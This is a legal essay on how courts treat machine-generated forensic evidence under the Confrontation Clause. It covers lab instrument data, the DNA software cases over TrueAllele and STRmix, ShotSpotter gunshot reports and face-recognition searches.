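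The main worry in the essay is that courts may lose authenticating evidence they have been getting as a side effect of confrontation. Longoni, for example, had to explain his laboratory's procedures because the prosecution needed a live witness. If a printout can be admitted without one, the prosecution may not offer that explanation. Many laboratories keep electronic records of each sample's movements, which the defense can usually obtain, but a defendant without much money may struggle to find someone to examine the records.

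### The question Justice Sotomayor left open

The Supreme Court came close to ruling on machine output in *Bullcoming*. New Mexico's courts had described the absent analyst, Curtis Caylor, as a "mere scrivener" who copied down a number from the machine. The Court disagreed because Caylor had certified much more than the number. He stated that the blood arrived with its seal unbroken, that the sample number matched the report number, and that he had followed a particular procedure. By leaving the "remarks" section blank, he also indicated that nothing had gone wrong. A lawyer could question him about these claims, which the machine's data could not establish.

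Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately about the ruling's limits. She said the Court had not decided whether a state could introduce a machine's raw data together with an expert's testimony, "assuming an adequate chain of custody foundation," or what would happen if the witness were a supervisor who had watched the test.

Her reservation sometimes helps prosecutors, but it does not support every use they now make of it. She assumes that the prosecution has properly established where the sample came from, which the defendant often wants to dispute. She also leaves the constitutional question open.

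*Smith* did not settle the matter. Arizona told the Supreme Court that Longoni had relied partly on graphs of raw data from Rast's tests, but Kagan's opinion does not analyze the graphs separately from Rast's notes. Judges can therefore argue either that the Court rejected an opinion based partly on machine data or that it never considered machine data.

### Recasting laboratory work as machine data

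In *The Right to Confrontation after Smith v. Arizona*, a set of training slides, North Carolina public defender David Andrews lists machine-generated data among the theories emerging now that substitute testimony is harder to defend. This theory helps prosecutors because, if the absent analyst's contribution counts as machine output, there is no absent human witness for the defendant to confront.

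The North Carolina Supreme Court (2025) gave this theory strong support in *State v. Lester*, a case about phone records. The court held that data are neither hearsay nor testimonial if they are "truly machine-generated," meaning produced by a computer and not a person. It gave a chromatograph's analysis of a blood sample as an example. Andrews replies that this passage conflicts with *Smith* and is arguably dicta, which does not bind later courts because it was unnecessary to the decision. The comparison does seem weak, because someone has to prepare the blood for a chromatograph, while a phone company's computer can log a call without any such preparation.

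North Carolina's intermediate appeals court has not applied *Lester* consistently. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) describes three rulings issued within about a month of each other:

- In *State v. Phillips* (May 6), the court let a nurse testify that photographs taken by another nurse showed signs of strangulation. It reasoned that she could examine the photographs for herself. But it distinguished drug and DNA tests, whose accuracy depends on whether the absent analyst performed them correctly.
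- In *State v. Holt* (May 20), the court found an error in a blood-alcohol case even though the witness had reviewed the data, done his own calculations and approved the original analyst's report. He admitted that he had not been able to check the sample for clotting, fermentation, leaks or air bubbles.
- In *State v. Wise* (June 3), the court allowed a supervisor to testify about toxicology tests that another analyst had run. It treated the values in the report as instrument output, which became a human interpretation only when the supervisor reviewed and certified them.

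*Holt* and *Wise* are difficult to reconcile. A reviewer who never saw the sample cannot rule out a leaking vial, whether the test is for alcohol or for other drugs. The panels differed in that one looked at how the number was produced and the other at who interpreted it. The state's supreme court temporarily stayed *Holt* in June 2026.

That court also agreed to review *State v. Clark*, in which the lower court had rejected a substitute's testimony about a drug test. The justices must consider whether *Smith* conflicts with their own 2013 decision allowing such testimony, according to *State v. Clark*, a summary by NCAJ, a lawyers' association that filed a brief in the case. In February 2026, prosecutors argued that an appeals court had misread *Smith* when it threw out a drug conviction (Lowrey, 2026, *Row Over Forensic Expert Testimony Hits NC High Court*).

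*State of New Mexico v. Christopher Eric Gabaldon* (2026), a sexual assault case in the New Mexico Court of Appeals, is one of the clearest rulings for the prosecution. A private laboratory processed the samples in what the state called an "assembly line." Technicians extracted the DNA and ran it through machines, and an analyst, Kelsey Dawson, interpreted the data. She concluded that DNA from the victim's samples matched Gabaldon's profile. The prosecution listed the technicians as witnesses but later dropped all of them.

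The trial judge excluded Dawson because her conclusion depended on what the technicians had done and entered into the machine. The appeals court reversed. Dawson was going to describe the six steps of DNA analysis in general and then give the results, without saying that anyone had followed those steps in this case. The court thought she was only presuming they had, and that the defense could challenge the presumption by questioning her. It relied on New Mexico precedent that raw data are not testimonial, and said *Smith* had not changed this.

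The court's one good point was that Dawson was the first and only analyst to interpret the data. Unlike Longoni, she was not standing in for someone who had already reached the same conclusion. Levine's position in *Washington* was similar to Dawson's. A defendant can ask such a witness about the interpretation and get a real answer.

The presumption is harder to defend. If Dawson had a reason to think the technicians followed the correct steps in this case, it probably came from their records, so her opinion relied on their statements. If she had no such reason, it is unclear why the court should trust the data. After *Lester*, Dixon raised a related concern in *Machine-Generated Data, Lab Tests, and the Confrontation Clause* that an expert who does not know how a laboratory generated its data may have trouble satisfying Rule 702.

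The Fourth Circuit, which decided *Washington*, has become more skeptical of this kind of testimony. In *United States v. Otis Drayton, Jr* (2015), it relied on *Washington* to let an expert testify about a blood test that technicians had run. In *United States v. Trevor Seward* (2025), a DNA expert described her laboratory's usual procedures and then said that the "lab analyzed" the swabs. The court thought this obviously implied that the absent analyst had followed those procedures. It said that prosecutors could not avoid *Smith* by leaving out questions about the analyst's work, an approach close to what the New Mexico court allowed. But it did not decide whether the analyst's statements were testimonial, and it upheld Seward's conviction.

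Massachusetts's highest court found that reasoning persuasive in *Gordon*. Elana Gordon, a lawyer, was accused of smuggling 61 strips of the opioid medication Suboxone to a jail inmate by disguising them as legal papers. Kimberly Dunlap tested one strip and then left the laboratory. Carrie LaBelle, who had reviewed Dunlap's file, testified that the data supported identifying it as Suboxone.

All seven justices agreed that the instrument's printout was not testimonial hearsay, but five held that LaBelle's opinion violated the Confrontation Clause because she had to trust Dunlap's notes about which strip Dunlap had tested and how she had prepared it. When the prosecutor asked whether her opinion came from someone else's work or from her own review of the raw data, LaBelle answered that she was relying on the "actual case file," which included the notes. The majority did not decide whether an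 expert opinion based on raw data alone would violate the Clause.

Justice Georges, joined by one colleague, would have allowed LaBelle's opinion. In his view, an expert who independently interprets machine data is giving her own evidence, and the defendant can question her about it. He thought the Constitution does not require "cross-examination of a machine" or of every technician who performs a mechanical step. He still voted to overturn the conviction because LaBelle had also repeated the contents of Dunlap's notes.

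Georges is right that a rule requiring every technician to testify would be impractical, and the majority did not adopt one. It expressly left open cases involving several analysts or purely ministerial tasks. But LaBelle's skill at reading a graph could not show that the graph came from one of Gordon's strips. The laboratory had 60 more strips, and the record contains no explanation of why nobody tested another.

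Other courts have made the same objection. In *State v. Hall-Haught* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court rejected a supervisor's testimony about the level of THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, in a driver's blood. The supervisor and the technician had worked from the same test, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in how the technician ran it, although a lower court had reasoned that they reached the THC figure independently. Maine's highest court ruled similarly in *State v. Thomas* (2025), where a chemist matched data to the known profile of fentanyl but relied on an absent colleague's report that the data came from the defendant's samples.

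NC Criminal Law advises trial judges to identify exactly which statements the defendant objects to and what information the expert used. Doing so would at least stop lawyers from calling an entire laboratory file "raw data." A judge could accept that a chromatograph's graph is not hearsay and still require evidence from a person about the label on the vial.

Automation may leave judges with fewer human statements to separate from machine output. The Harvard Law Review essay describes analyzers that display "Positive" or "Negative" for each substance and need people only to prepare the samples. Sites argues that whether the Confrontation Clause applies should depend on how much control an operator has over a machine, and concludes that defendants would have no right to question the operators of many modern machines. He finds that result troubling, and expects the right to become rarer as machines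 need less human help.

Maddox expects AI to weaken confrontation rights further, because courts exempt output from confrontation when they consider it too autonomous to attribute to a person. This gives prosecutors a reason to emphasize how little people contributed. For instance, Mosher's testimony that Cybercheck is entirely automated would help a prosecutor argue that its reports contain no human statement.

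## DNA software: the TrueAllele cases

Probabilistic genotyping software does much of the interpretation that the instruments in the last section left to people. Crime laboratories use it on samples that contain DNA from several people, or too little DNA for an analyst to read with confidence. More than a dozen such programs exist, according to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*. Many of the court disputes concern TrueAllele, because its maker, the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, treats the source code as a trade secret.

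### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory first extracts DNA from a swab and copies certain segments millions of times. Each segment has a known location in the genome, called a locus, and its length varies from person to person. Everyone has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. An instrument sorts the copies by length and draws a chart of peaks. A peak's position shows the fragment's length, and its height shows roughly how much of that fragment the sample contained.

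DNA from one person produces one or two peaks at each locus, which an analyst can compare directly with a suspect's. DNA from two people can produce up to four peaks at a locus, and fewer if they share alleles. The copying process also creates small false peaks next to the real ones. When there is very little DNA, an allele may not show up ("drop-out"), or a stray fragment may add an extra peak ("drop-in").

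Laboratories traditionally dealt with this by ignoring peaks below a certain height, which can mean discarding most of the evidence. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore describes the murder of a man who was strangled in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord in April 2010. The New York State Police laboratory found DNA mixtures on the cord and on the victim's shirt collar and forearm. Its analyst could use only 4 of 15 loci, and calculated that about 1 person in 1,088 would fit the mixture on the back of the collar by chance. The laboratory could not calculate a figure for the cord.

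The state then sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele uses all the peaks, including the low ones, and works roughly as follows:

1. An analyst loads the data and tells the program how many people to assume contributed.
2. The program tries out a genotype (a pair of alleles) for each contributor, along with each person's share of the DNA, and calculates how well this combination would explain the peaks.
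3. It changes the combination slightly and calculates again, over and over, spending more time on combinations that explain the peaks well. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo and have used it since the 1950s.
4. From these trials, it gives each possible genotype at each locus a probability.
5. Only then does it consider the suspect. At each locus, it divides the probability of the suspect's genotype by the share of the population with that genotype. It multiplies the results from all the loci.

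The program's final output is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If the program gives the suspect's genotype a probability of 60% at some locus, and 5% of the population has that genotype, the ratio for that locus is 12. Multiplying the ratios for ten such loci gives about 62 billion, so even a trace of DNA can yield a very large number. If the program gives the suspect's genotype only 1% at another locus where 5% of the population has it, the ratio there is 0.2, and the total falls by a factor of five.

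TrueAllele calculated that the DNA evidence from the amplifier cord was 5.88 billion times more probable if the defendant, John Wakefield, had contributed to it than if an unrelated Black person had. For the back of the collar, the ratio was 170 quintillion.

Judges can misstate these numbers. DiFiore wrote that Wakefield was 5.88 billion times more likely to be a contributor than an unrelated person. Strictly, the ratio means that the peaks are 5.88 billion times more probable if Wakefield contributed than if an unrelated person did. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, which the software doesn't use.

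### What people decide

Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, played down the analyst's role when he testified about TrueAllele: "The computer does the work, we don't, we just set up the variables." But the variables can change the answer. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* (2025) explains that experts must judge which peaks are real and estimate how many people contributed. In casework, nobody knows the true number. TrueAllele's analysts also decide how long to run the program, whether repeated runs agree well enough, and whether to rerun it with an extra contributor or an allowance for damaged DNA.

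Someone must also choose the rival hypothesis, which is usually that an unrelated person left the DNA. The ratio would usually be much lower if the alternative were the suspect's brother, because brothers share many alleles.

Programmers made other choices when they wrote the code, such as how much peak heights should vary and how often to expect drop-out. *When algorithms testify* (2026) stresses that the process is not fully automatic because an analyst oversees the important decisions. That is true of settings such as the number of contributors, and a lawyer can ask the analyst why she assumed two. But the analyst may not know how the program models drop-out.

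### *Wakefield*: the program's creator testifies

Before trial, Wakefield asked for TrueAllele's source code. His lawyer argued that the program was doing an analyst's job, so the code was the witness against Wakefield and Perlin was only a substitute. The trial judge asked how one cross-examines a computer program. The lawyer replied that defense experts would study the code, and the lawyer would then question Perlin about what they found. The judge denied the request, reasoning that Wakefield could question Perlin without it. Perlin testified, as did the state analyst who had produced the DNA data. The jury convicted Wakefield of murder and robbery.

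New York's highest court unanimously upheld the conviction but split four to three over the software. Writing for the majority, DiFiore agreed with Wakefield that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request for use against him. The Fourth Circuit had treated a chromatograph's printout as nobody's statement, but the New York majority looked for people behind the report. It said the source code could not be the declarant because it "is not an entity that can be cross-examined," and emphasized that an analyst had set the program's parameters and that Perlin, who fully understood its methods, had answered questions at trial.

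This reasoning works best when the program's creator testifies. Perlin said that the main barrier to adopting the method was the difficulty of educating analysts well enough to testify about it. If a state laboratory buys and runs the software, the defendant will probably face an analyst who knows the settings but cannot explain why the program weighed a faint peak as it did. Roth's objection that a programmer is not the source of a program's conclusions also applies, because Perlin knew how TrueAllele was supposed to work but could not have mentally calculated its result for the cord.

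Wakefield's better argument was that he needed the code to question Perlin properly. The majority held that he had not preserved this argument for appeal. It also found that New York's discovery law at the time did not entitle him to the code and that he had never filed a motion showing a specific need for it. *Wakefield* therefore leaves largely open whether a defendant may need the code to question a witness, although it rejects the idea that the code is itself a witness.

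Judge Jenny Rivera, joined by two colleagues, thought the trial judge should have excluded the TrueAllele results. She compared Cybergenetics to a student who writes the right formula and an answer on a math exam without showing the work. A teacher can check the student's answer, but nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a crime-scene sample. Rivera still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Three witnesses said Wakefield had confessed to them, and he did not dispute that he had been in the apartment.

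The case was also a poor test of whether inspecting the code would help. Wakefield's own expert, Gary Skuse, agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, and suggested only that it might have got there indirectly.

Wakefield's lawyer, Hug, then asked the U.S. Supreme Court in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022) whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of such code. The Court's later ruling in *Smith* did not address that question. *Smith* has mattered more for the laboratory work done before any software is used. The recent DNA rulings in *Seward* (2025) and *Gabaldon* (2026) concerned laboratory staff who never testified, a complaint Wakefield could not make about the analyst who had run his samples.

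### *Pickett*: access to the code before a hearing

A year before *Wakefield*, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered the release of TrueAllele's code in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken as he fled. Conventional methods did not work on some of the DNA samples, so the state turned to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask, but did not link the other suspect to any sample.

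The state asked for a *Frye* hearing, at which a judge would decide whether TrueAllele was generally accepted among scientists. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers requested TrueAllele's source code and the records of its design, testing and known bugs.

Cybergenetics offered to let a defense expert read the code on a computer the company provided, under video surveillance and with only handwritten notes allowed. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The company later relaxed some of the conditions but kept the penalty and the ban on electronic notes. Pickett's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. He objected that a rigorous inspection required running the code as well as reading it.

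Perlin argued that reviewing the code was unnecessary and hardly practical. He estimated that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The appeals court used this estimate against him, reasoning that if reading the code would take that long, an expert with a pen in a supervised room could not do a meaningful review.

The court ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order that would restrict who could see it and how they could use it. In future cases, defendants who want the code of novel DNA software must show a particular need for it. Judges are to consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, whether a protective order can safeguard the company, and anything unusual about the case.

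The court in *Pickett* decided only what the defense needed to challenge the software at the hearing, and said that any confrontation problem at trial could wait. Its ruling therefore did not contradict *Wakefield* on the Sixth Amendment, but the two courts disagreed about whether a judge can find a program generally accepted when nobody outside the company has checked its code.

### Trade secrets and validation studies

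Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would value his code. The judges accepted that the code was a trade secret, but reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from stealing information, not to hide relevant evidence from someone accused of a crime. Courts in civil cases often order companies to disclose source code under protective orders, and New Jersey's supreme court had ordered a manufacturer to disclose the code of a breath-testing machine.

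The code of at least one competitor, EuroForMix, is already public, so this kind of software can be made without secrecy, but disclosure may still worry a company that depends on selling its software. Rivera noted that Perlin had offered Cybergenetics' code to defense experts in some later cases, subject to conditions, while a federal court in Pennsylvania recorded a refusal in 2021.

Perlin also argues that nobody needs the code, because validation studies show whether the program gets the right answers. The New York State Police laboratory tested TrueAllele on mixtures of up to four people, and the program distinguished the contributors from staff members who had not contributed. By the time of *Pickett*, there were 36 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. A Pennsylvania court accepted Perlin's argument in 2012, and the New Jersey judges counted eighteen courts that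 had rejected requests for an independent review of the code.

The New Jersey judges said later courts had built a "house of cards" by relying on the Pennsylvania ruling. The Pennsylvania court had relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin co-wrote both. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and had given professional guidance on the seventh. In 2016, a presidential science council had said that developers may properly test their own methods, but that other groups must test them too.

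It is also often unclear which version of TrueAllele the researchers tested. Perlin testified that the program had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999 and that his team had "made no effort to preserve" the old versions. Rivera pointed out that only one of Perlin's published studies identified the version tested. Upturn, an advocacy group that filed a brief in *Pickett*, said that the version used in that case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. A programmer can introduce a mistake while fixing something else, so a good result for one version is weaker evidence that the next one works.

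The New Jersey judges also argued that a laboratory can check a breath-testing machine against a blood sample, but no instrument can measure the true likelihood ratio of a DNA mixture, so inspecting the code was the closest substitute. This seems to go too far, because testers can still check whether the ratios are statistically sound over many samples. If they are, a non-contributor will get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in every 1,000 comparisons on average. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023) recommends this general kind of check, called calibration.

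Calibration cannot directly check a ratio of 170 quintillion because nobody can run enough comparisons, so the accuracy of a number that large depends on the program's model being right. Inspecting the code could show whether the program carries out the method its makers describe, but it would not prove the model right.

### Errors in two other programs

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors used its results in thousands of cases. The office fought to keep the code secret until a federal judge ordered its disclosure. Adams and other reviewers then found an undocumented function that removed certain loci from the calculation, without notifying the user, when a sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. Two software experts told the New Jersey court that the function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The office later stopped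 using FST.

This is the best evidence for the defense side. FST had been through several validation studies, and its developers had described their method in publications and sworn testimony, but the program did something different from what they described. One article the New Jersey court cited suggests that the function was in the code after a validation study. If programmers added it after the testing, the study could not have detected it.

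The errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, partly support the opposite conclusion. According to the same two experts, the Queensland miscode that Roth describes affected 60 criminal cases, and the authorities had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. The New Jersey court was inconsistent about how the STRmix errors were found. It first credited a code review, but later conceded that testing had found them before anyone spotted them by reading the code. Within two weeks of the ruling, STRmix (2021) published *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett*, complaining that several of the briefs had misdescribed its program.

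If testing found the Queensland mistake, that supports Perlin's view that testing is how to catch errors. But the mistake had been in the program for nearly three years, while prosecutors used its results. A review of the code might have found it sooner, though reviewers can miss errors too.

### Two programs and one plastic bag

A defendant who cannot get the code can ask an expert to run a rival program on the same data. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal drug case in California where two programs were run this way. The accused man had asked for DNA tests on drug packaging, and both programs supported his claim that he had not left DNA on one plastic bag. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in his favor, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Unusually, the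 prosecution tried to keep the DNA evidence out of court, and Thompson advised the prosecution.

Under Bayes' theorem, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the odds that the man's DNA is on the bag at 1 to 1,000, STRmix's ratio lowers them to 1 to 24,000, and TrueAllele's lowers them to between 1 to 1.2 billion and 1 to 16.7 billion. These results differ by a factor of at least 50,000, but a juror would probably treat them the same way, because the man's DNA is almost certainly not on the bag in either case.

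The gap would matter much more if the other evidence were strong. If a reliable witness had seen the man handling the bag, the odds before the test might be 100 to 1 that his DNA was on it. After STRmix's result the odds would still be about 4 to 1, a probability of 81%, so a juror who trusted that result would think his DNA was probably there. After TrueAllele's lower figure they would be 1 to 12,000, and a juror who trusted that figure would be nearly certain that it was not.

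Thompson traced the difference to several causes, including the programs' models, their estimates of each person's share of the DNA, and an "ad hoc" procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. People connected with both programs replied that the main cause was the laboratory's STRmix threshold. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below a height of 40 units, which left it with 24 peaks, while TrueAllele used 210. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in a commentary on Thompson's article, reran STRmix with different thresholds. Kalafut and colleagues, some of whom develop STRmix, also tried changing the number of contributors.

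| Lowest peak height used | People assumed in the mixture | STRmix's ratio in the man's favor | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| 40 | 2 | 24 | The analyst in the case |
| 25 | 2 | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 25 | 3 | 20 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 20 | 2 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 | 2 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |

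The teams did not use identical settings, so only the large differences are informative. With a low threshold, STRmix produced a result close to TrueAllele's, which supports the view that the amount of data explains most of the gap. Perlin and colleagues also claimed that more data yielded more information, but their own results don't fully support this, since lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks and made the result weaker.

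The number of contributors mattered even more. Assuming a third person removed nearly all of the evidence in the man's favor. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person in the data and thought adding one was a mistake. They are probably right about this bag, but two competent analysts could easily disagree about the number in a messier mixture, and a reader couldn't tell from the likelihood ratio alone that they had disagreed.

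Thompson recommended that analysts rerun difficult samples with different thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues objected that this would tempt people to pick the ratio they wanted. A low threshold also lets in false peaks, and an analyst with several ratios can't tell which is best. They compared this to hearing two different weather forecasts, where the listener learns that forecasts can differ but can't tell which to believe without knowing each forecaster's record.

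The analogy is good, but a defense lawyer can still use the disagreement. It shows which assumptions matter in this case, so the lawyer knows to ask the analyst why the threshold was 40. Agreement between two programs would be less useful than it sounds, since both might share the same mistaken assumption.

In the bag case, both programs favored the same side. They seem to have disagreed more seriously in *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case involving scrapings from under the victim's fingernails. Kalafut and colleagues report that STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of the suspect being a contributor. Perlin wrote in an email that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match, with results near neutral at best. If the prior odds that the suspect's DNA was there were 1 to 1,000, STRmix's ratio would raise them to 300 to 1, while a neutral result would leave them unchanged.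 The TrueAllele result in this comparison comes from the email, and the two programs may again have used different thresholds.

Such conflicts may be uncommon. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the likelihood ratios STRmix and EuroForMix produce for mixtures generally differ by no more than a factor of ten. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) found some mixtures for which STRmix's ratio was over 1,000 times EuroForMix's, and others for which the reverse was true. They also acknowledged having misused EuroForMix, which may explain some of those gaps.

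### NIST's review

In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a draft review of this research. The draft found too little public data for outsiders to assess the methods independently, according to HSToday, a security news site. NIST says it received 63 sets of comments on the draft, totaling almost 450 pages. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), covers 20 published comparisons between programs and discusses what data independent assessors need. It also discusses testing with samples similar to those in actual cases, which Thompson considers essential.

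Butler and colleagues separate the question of whose DNA is in a sample from the question of how it got there. The second question comes up more often now that laboratories can build a profile from a few skin cells. A likelihood ratio from TrueAllele or STRmix is relevant only to the first. Skuse suggested that Wakefield's DNA had reached the amplifier cord indirectly, which is a claim about how it got there, so TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code could not have been used to settle it.

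## Gunshot, face-recognition and location reports used to find suspects

The police in the TrueAllele cases already had suspects and wanted to know whose DNA was on the evidence. Investigators also use software earlier, to learn that a crime has happened or to find a suspect. Confrontation rights are harder to invoke against these earlier reports. A court may decide that a system produced its report to get officers to the scene, not to serve as evidence. And prosecutors may never mention the search that led police to a suspect.

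### How ShotSpotter locates a gunshot

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Police departments pay its maker, SoundThinking, to cover particular neighborhoods. Two members of Pennsylvania's supreme court, Chief Justice Todd (2023), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, and Justice Wecht (2023), in a concurring opinion in the same case, describe a process that takes about a minute:

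1. Sensors record a loud bang and the exact time it reached each of them.
2. An algorithm works out the location from the differences between those times. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if one sensor records the bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. Comparing several sensors narrows this down to a point.
3. A second algorithm filters out noises such as fireworks.
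4. An employee in California listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether it was gunfire. If so, the employee alerts the local police.

The company can later print the time, place and number of shots in an "Investigative Lead Summary."

### *Weeden*: a report made in an emergency

Two women were driving through Pittsburgh with a child one evening in December 2018 when, they said, Angelo Weeden blocked their car with his own and tried to pull a door open. They heard four shots as they drove away. Police found bullet damage on the car but no shell casings at the scene. Two defense witnesses testified that Weeden had spent the evening with them.

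Prosecutors gave the jury a ShotSpotter summary that placed two shots at an address on Shadeland Avenue at about 7:43 p.m. They introduced it through Richard Baumgart, a Pittsburgh detective who had trained with the program but had not helped prepare this summary. He was not sure whether a reviewer had checked its data. The jury convicted Weeden, and the judge sentenced him to 10 to 20 years in prison.

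Weeden argued on appeal that he should have been able to question whoever at the company had worked on the summary. The trial judge replied that Weeden had no right to cross-examine "a witness who simply does not exist" or whom he had not identified. An intermediate appeals court agreed that cross-examination was impossible, because a computer had generated the summary and no individual was its author. The Fourth Circuit made the same argument about the chromatograph, but in the system used in Weeden's case, an employee normally makes the final decision.

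The state supreme court upheld the conviction on a different ground. Todd applied the primary purpose test, which depends on the main reason for making a statement, and compared the ShotSpotter data to a 911 call. The system had recorded the data to help police respond to an ongoing emergency. The data contained nothing about Weeden, who was not yet a suspect. Weeden pointed out that the company had produced the summary more than six months after the shooting, when the case against him was well underway. Todd thought that printing the data did not change its purpose, just as copying a 911 recording onto a disc would not change the purpose of the call.

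The court in Todd expressly left open whether a purely machine-generated statement can fall under the Confrontation Clause and whether this summary was such a statement, so it did not endorse the lower courts' view that there was no declarant. The emergency argument would apply equally to a human statement. If a neighbor had phoned 911 to report two shots, the prosecution could probably have played the call without having the neighbor testify.

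The ruling also has the odd effect of making the unreviewed summary easier for prosecutors to use than a more careful report. The summary carries a warning that the number, time and location of the shots could change after review by one of the company's forensic engineers. But an engineer who did that review for prosecutors would be making a statement for use at trial, so under *Melendez-Diaz* the prosecution would probably have to call the engineer to testify.

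### The reviewer who did not testify

Wecht joined the majority only because he considered the U.S. Supreme Court's precedents binding. He thought the lower courts were plainly wrong to say that Weeden had nobody to confront. The summary contained three audio recordings but listed only two shots, and Wecht inferred that a reviewer had rejected one of the sounds. He thought Weeden should have been able to question that reviewer.

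The inference is uncertain, because the three files might instead be recordings of the same two shots from three sensors. That uncertainty is a good reason to want the reviewer in court, where Weeden's lawyer could have asked what the recordings were and why the summary listed two shots when the women had heard four. The answers might have helped the prosecution, since, according to the summary, sensors can miss shots from small-caliber guns or in enclosed spaces. Baumgart could not say what had happened in this case.

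Wecht also noted that SoundThinking advertises the summaries to prosecutors as "Litigation Support," so their use at trials is intentional. Yet the summary includes advice to use it only for initial investigation and to corroborate it with evidence such as shell casings, which the police never found.

Weeden might have done better to raise these points under the ordinary evidence rules. His lawyers had not challenged the summary's reliability at trial, so the supreme court refused to consider that issue. In another concurring opinion in *Weeden*, Justice Brobson (2023) was not "entirely at ease" with the trial judge's decision to admit the summary over a hearsay objection. He suggested that the court's evidence committee review whether its rules were adequate for computer-generated evidence. In *People v. Robinson* (2022), an Illinois appeals court did find that a judge had wrongly admitted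 a ShotSpotter summary, but the prosecutors had conceded that it was testimonial.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that ShotSpotter alerts can help justify an arrest if other factors support them (Hall, 2026, *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*). An arrest requires much less proof than a conviction, and the right to confront witnesses applies at trial. A ShotSpotter reviewer's judgment can therefore help put someone in custody even if the defendant never gets to question the reviewer.

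### *Arteaga*: a search the prosecution did not plan to use

In November 2019, a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still from surveillance video to a New Jersey police center for a face-recognition search. An investigator there found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Instead, the detectives sent their raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there made a new still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match." The injured employee and the store's manager then each picked Arteaga's photograph from a set of six. The manager was not there during the robbery but remembered a man from an earlier visit.

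The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) explains how face-recognition searches work. The program reduces a face to a set of measurements, compares them with measurements from photographs in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. But people make several of the important choices. An operator selects the image and may edit it, for example by correcting the lighting or even changing the facial expression. Someone then decides which candidate to pass on to the investigators.

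Prosecutors planned to present only the two witnesses' identifications. Because they were not offering the search result as evidence, the Confrontation Clause gave Arteaga no right to question the New York detective about it. He asked instead for 13 items of information about the search, including the source code and error rates.

This request fell under discovery, the process by which each side obtains information before trial. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused, including evidence that would undermine a prosecution witness, if it is material to guilt or punishment. Beyond that, a defendant depends largely on state rules. New Jersey's are broad and generally entitle defendants to relevant material, so a defendant elsewhere might get much less.

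Arteaga's trial judge denied the request for any material the prosecution had not already supplied. The judge reasoned that the software had produced only a photograph, that the police had arrested Arteaga because of the witnesses, and that the New York material was outside the prosecutors' control.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed in June 2023. It pointed out that if police build a set of photographs around a mistaken match, the witness cannot choose the real robber, whose picture is not included. Face recognition may make this problem worse, because the software looks for people who resemble the robber. A witness who picks the suspect may be noticing the same resemblance, in which case the identification does little to confirm the match.

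Prosecutors called the information's value to the defense "purely speculative." The court replied that nobody could know whether it would help Arteaga without seeing it. This exposes a weakness in *Brady*, which relies on prosecutors to recognize favorable evidence, which they cannot easily do with software they have never examined. The court also held that the New York police had joined the prosecution team by running the search, so New Jersey's prosecutors had to obtain the information themselves. But the court refused to exclude the witnesses' identifications.

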